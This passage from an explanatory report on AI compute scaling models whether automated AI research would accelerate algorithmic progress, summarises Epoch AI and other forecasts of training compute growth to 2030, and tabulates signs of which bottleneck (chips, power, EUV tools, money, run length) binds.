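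$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta+\alpha\lambda}.$$

Without new chips, progress then speeds up if *αλ* is greater than *β* and slows down otherwise. The dispute is therefore about how much research labour matters and how fast ideas get harder to find.

Past growth can't settle whether progress would accelerate or slow, because a modest disagreement about how much labour matters relative to experiments reverses the conclusion. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms improved about 3.5-fold a year. Suppose that research compute grew fourfold a year and effective labour 1.5-fold, which is a guess. If labour and experiments matter equally (*α* = 0.5), *αλ/β* is 0.7 and progress slows. If *α* is 0.7, *αλ/β* is about 1.25 and progress accelerates.

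The equation also assumes that more thinking can always make up for fewer experiments. If researchers must test ideas at full scale, that assumption fails, and AI researchers would use up the good ideas that small experiments can check and then have to wait for compute. If better planning can replace most failed experiments, scarce chips would matter much less. The faster growth in time horizons in 2026 fits the second view slightly better, but human researchers still did part of the research behind it, and the number of chips was growing quickly.

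### Forecasts for 2027 to 2030

On its trend page, updated in November 2026, Epoch AI still expects training compute to grow about fivefold a year through 2030, assuming developers keep adding chips, lengthening training runs and buying better hardware. Its *AI in 2030*, published in 2025, defended a similar view and listed what could break the trend, including a loss of investor confidence, strict regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and AI that automates much of its own research.

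In other work, Epoch AI expects growth in training compute to slow. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of that growth since 2018, and Epoch AI expects them to reach a practical limit of nine months around 2027, with a 90% confidence interval of 2025 to 2029. Once runs stopped getting longer, fivefold annual growth would fall to 2.9-fold (5^(2/3)) unless developers bought more chips to compensate.

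Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that each larger step in compute takes longer to build. One of its examples was Meta's Hyperion site, which it dated to late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI now expects the site to have 3.7 million H100e by January 2028 if it keeps to schedule. Builders have shortened lead times for data centres, though not yet for fabs.

The forum essay *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* attributes the slowdown in training compute growth to limits on spending. It forecasts training systems of 2 GW in 2028 and 5 GW between 2029 and 2031, when each leading company would be spending about $100 billion a year on compute. After that, training compute would grow little faster than compute per dollar. Patel, by contrast, expects customers to be willing to pay for far more compute than that, and expects EUV machines to be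 the limit from 2028 or 2029.

These forecasts differ little for 2027, because companies have already ordered most of that year's chips, buildings and power. Each predicts something different for the years after:

| If this is the limit | What observers should see |
|---|---|
| Wafers or memory | Powered data centres waiting for chips, and high rents for old chips |
| Power | Chips sitting in storage, more than three months between sale and use, and early retirement of inefficient chips |
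| EUV machines | Finished cleanrooms waiting for tools from 2028 |
| Money | Cancelled orders, and falling rents even for the newest chips |
| Run length | Steady chip sales, but slower growth in the largest training runs |

Epoch AI found hints of a recent dip in sales growth, and Nvidia's Rubin should provide the earliest test of whether it was only a lull between chip generations. If the compute sold each quarter grows faster than 2.5-fold a year once Rubin ships in volume, the dip was temporary. If growth stays slower while chip rents keep rising, the cause is a shortage of parts or power. If growth stays slower and rents fall, the cause is a shortage of money.
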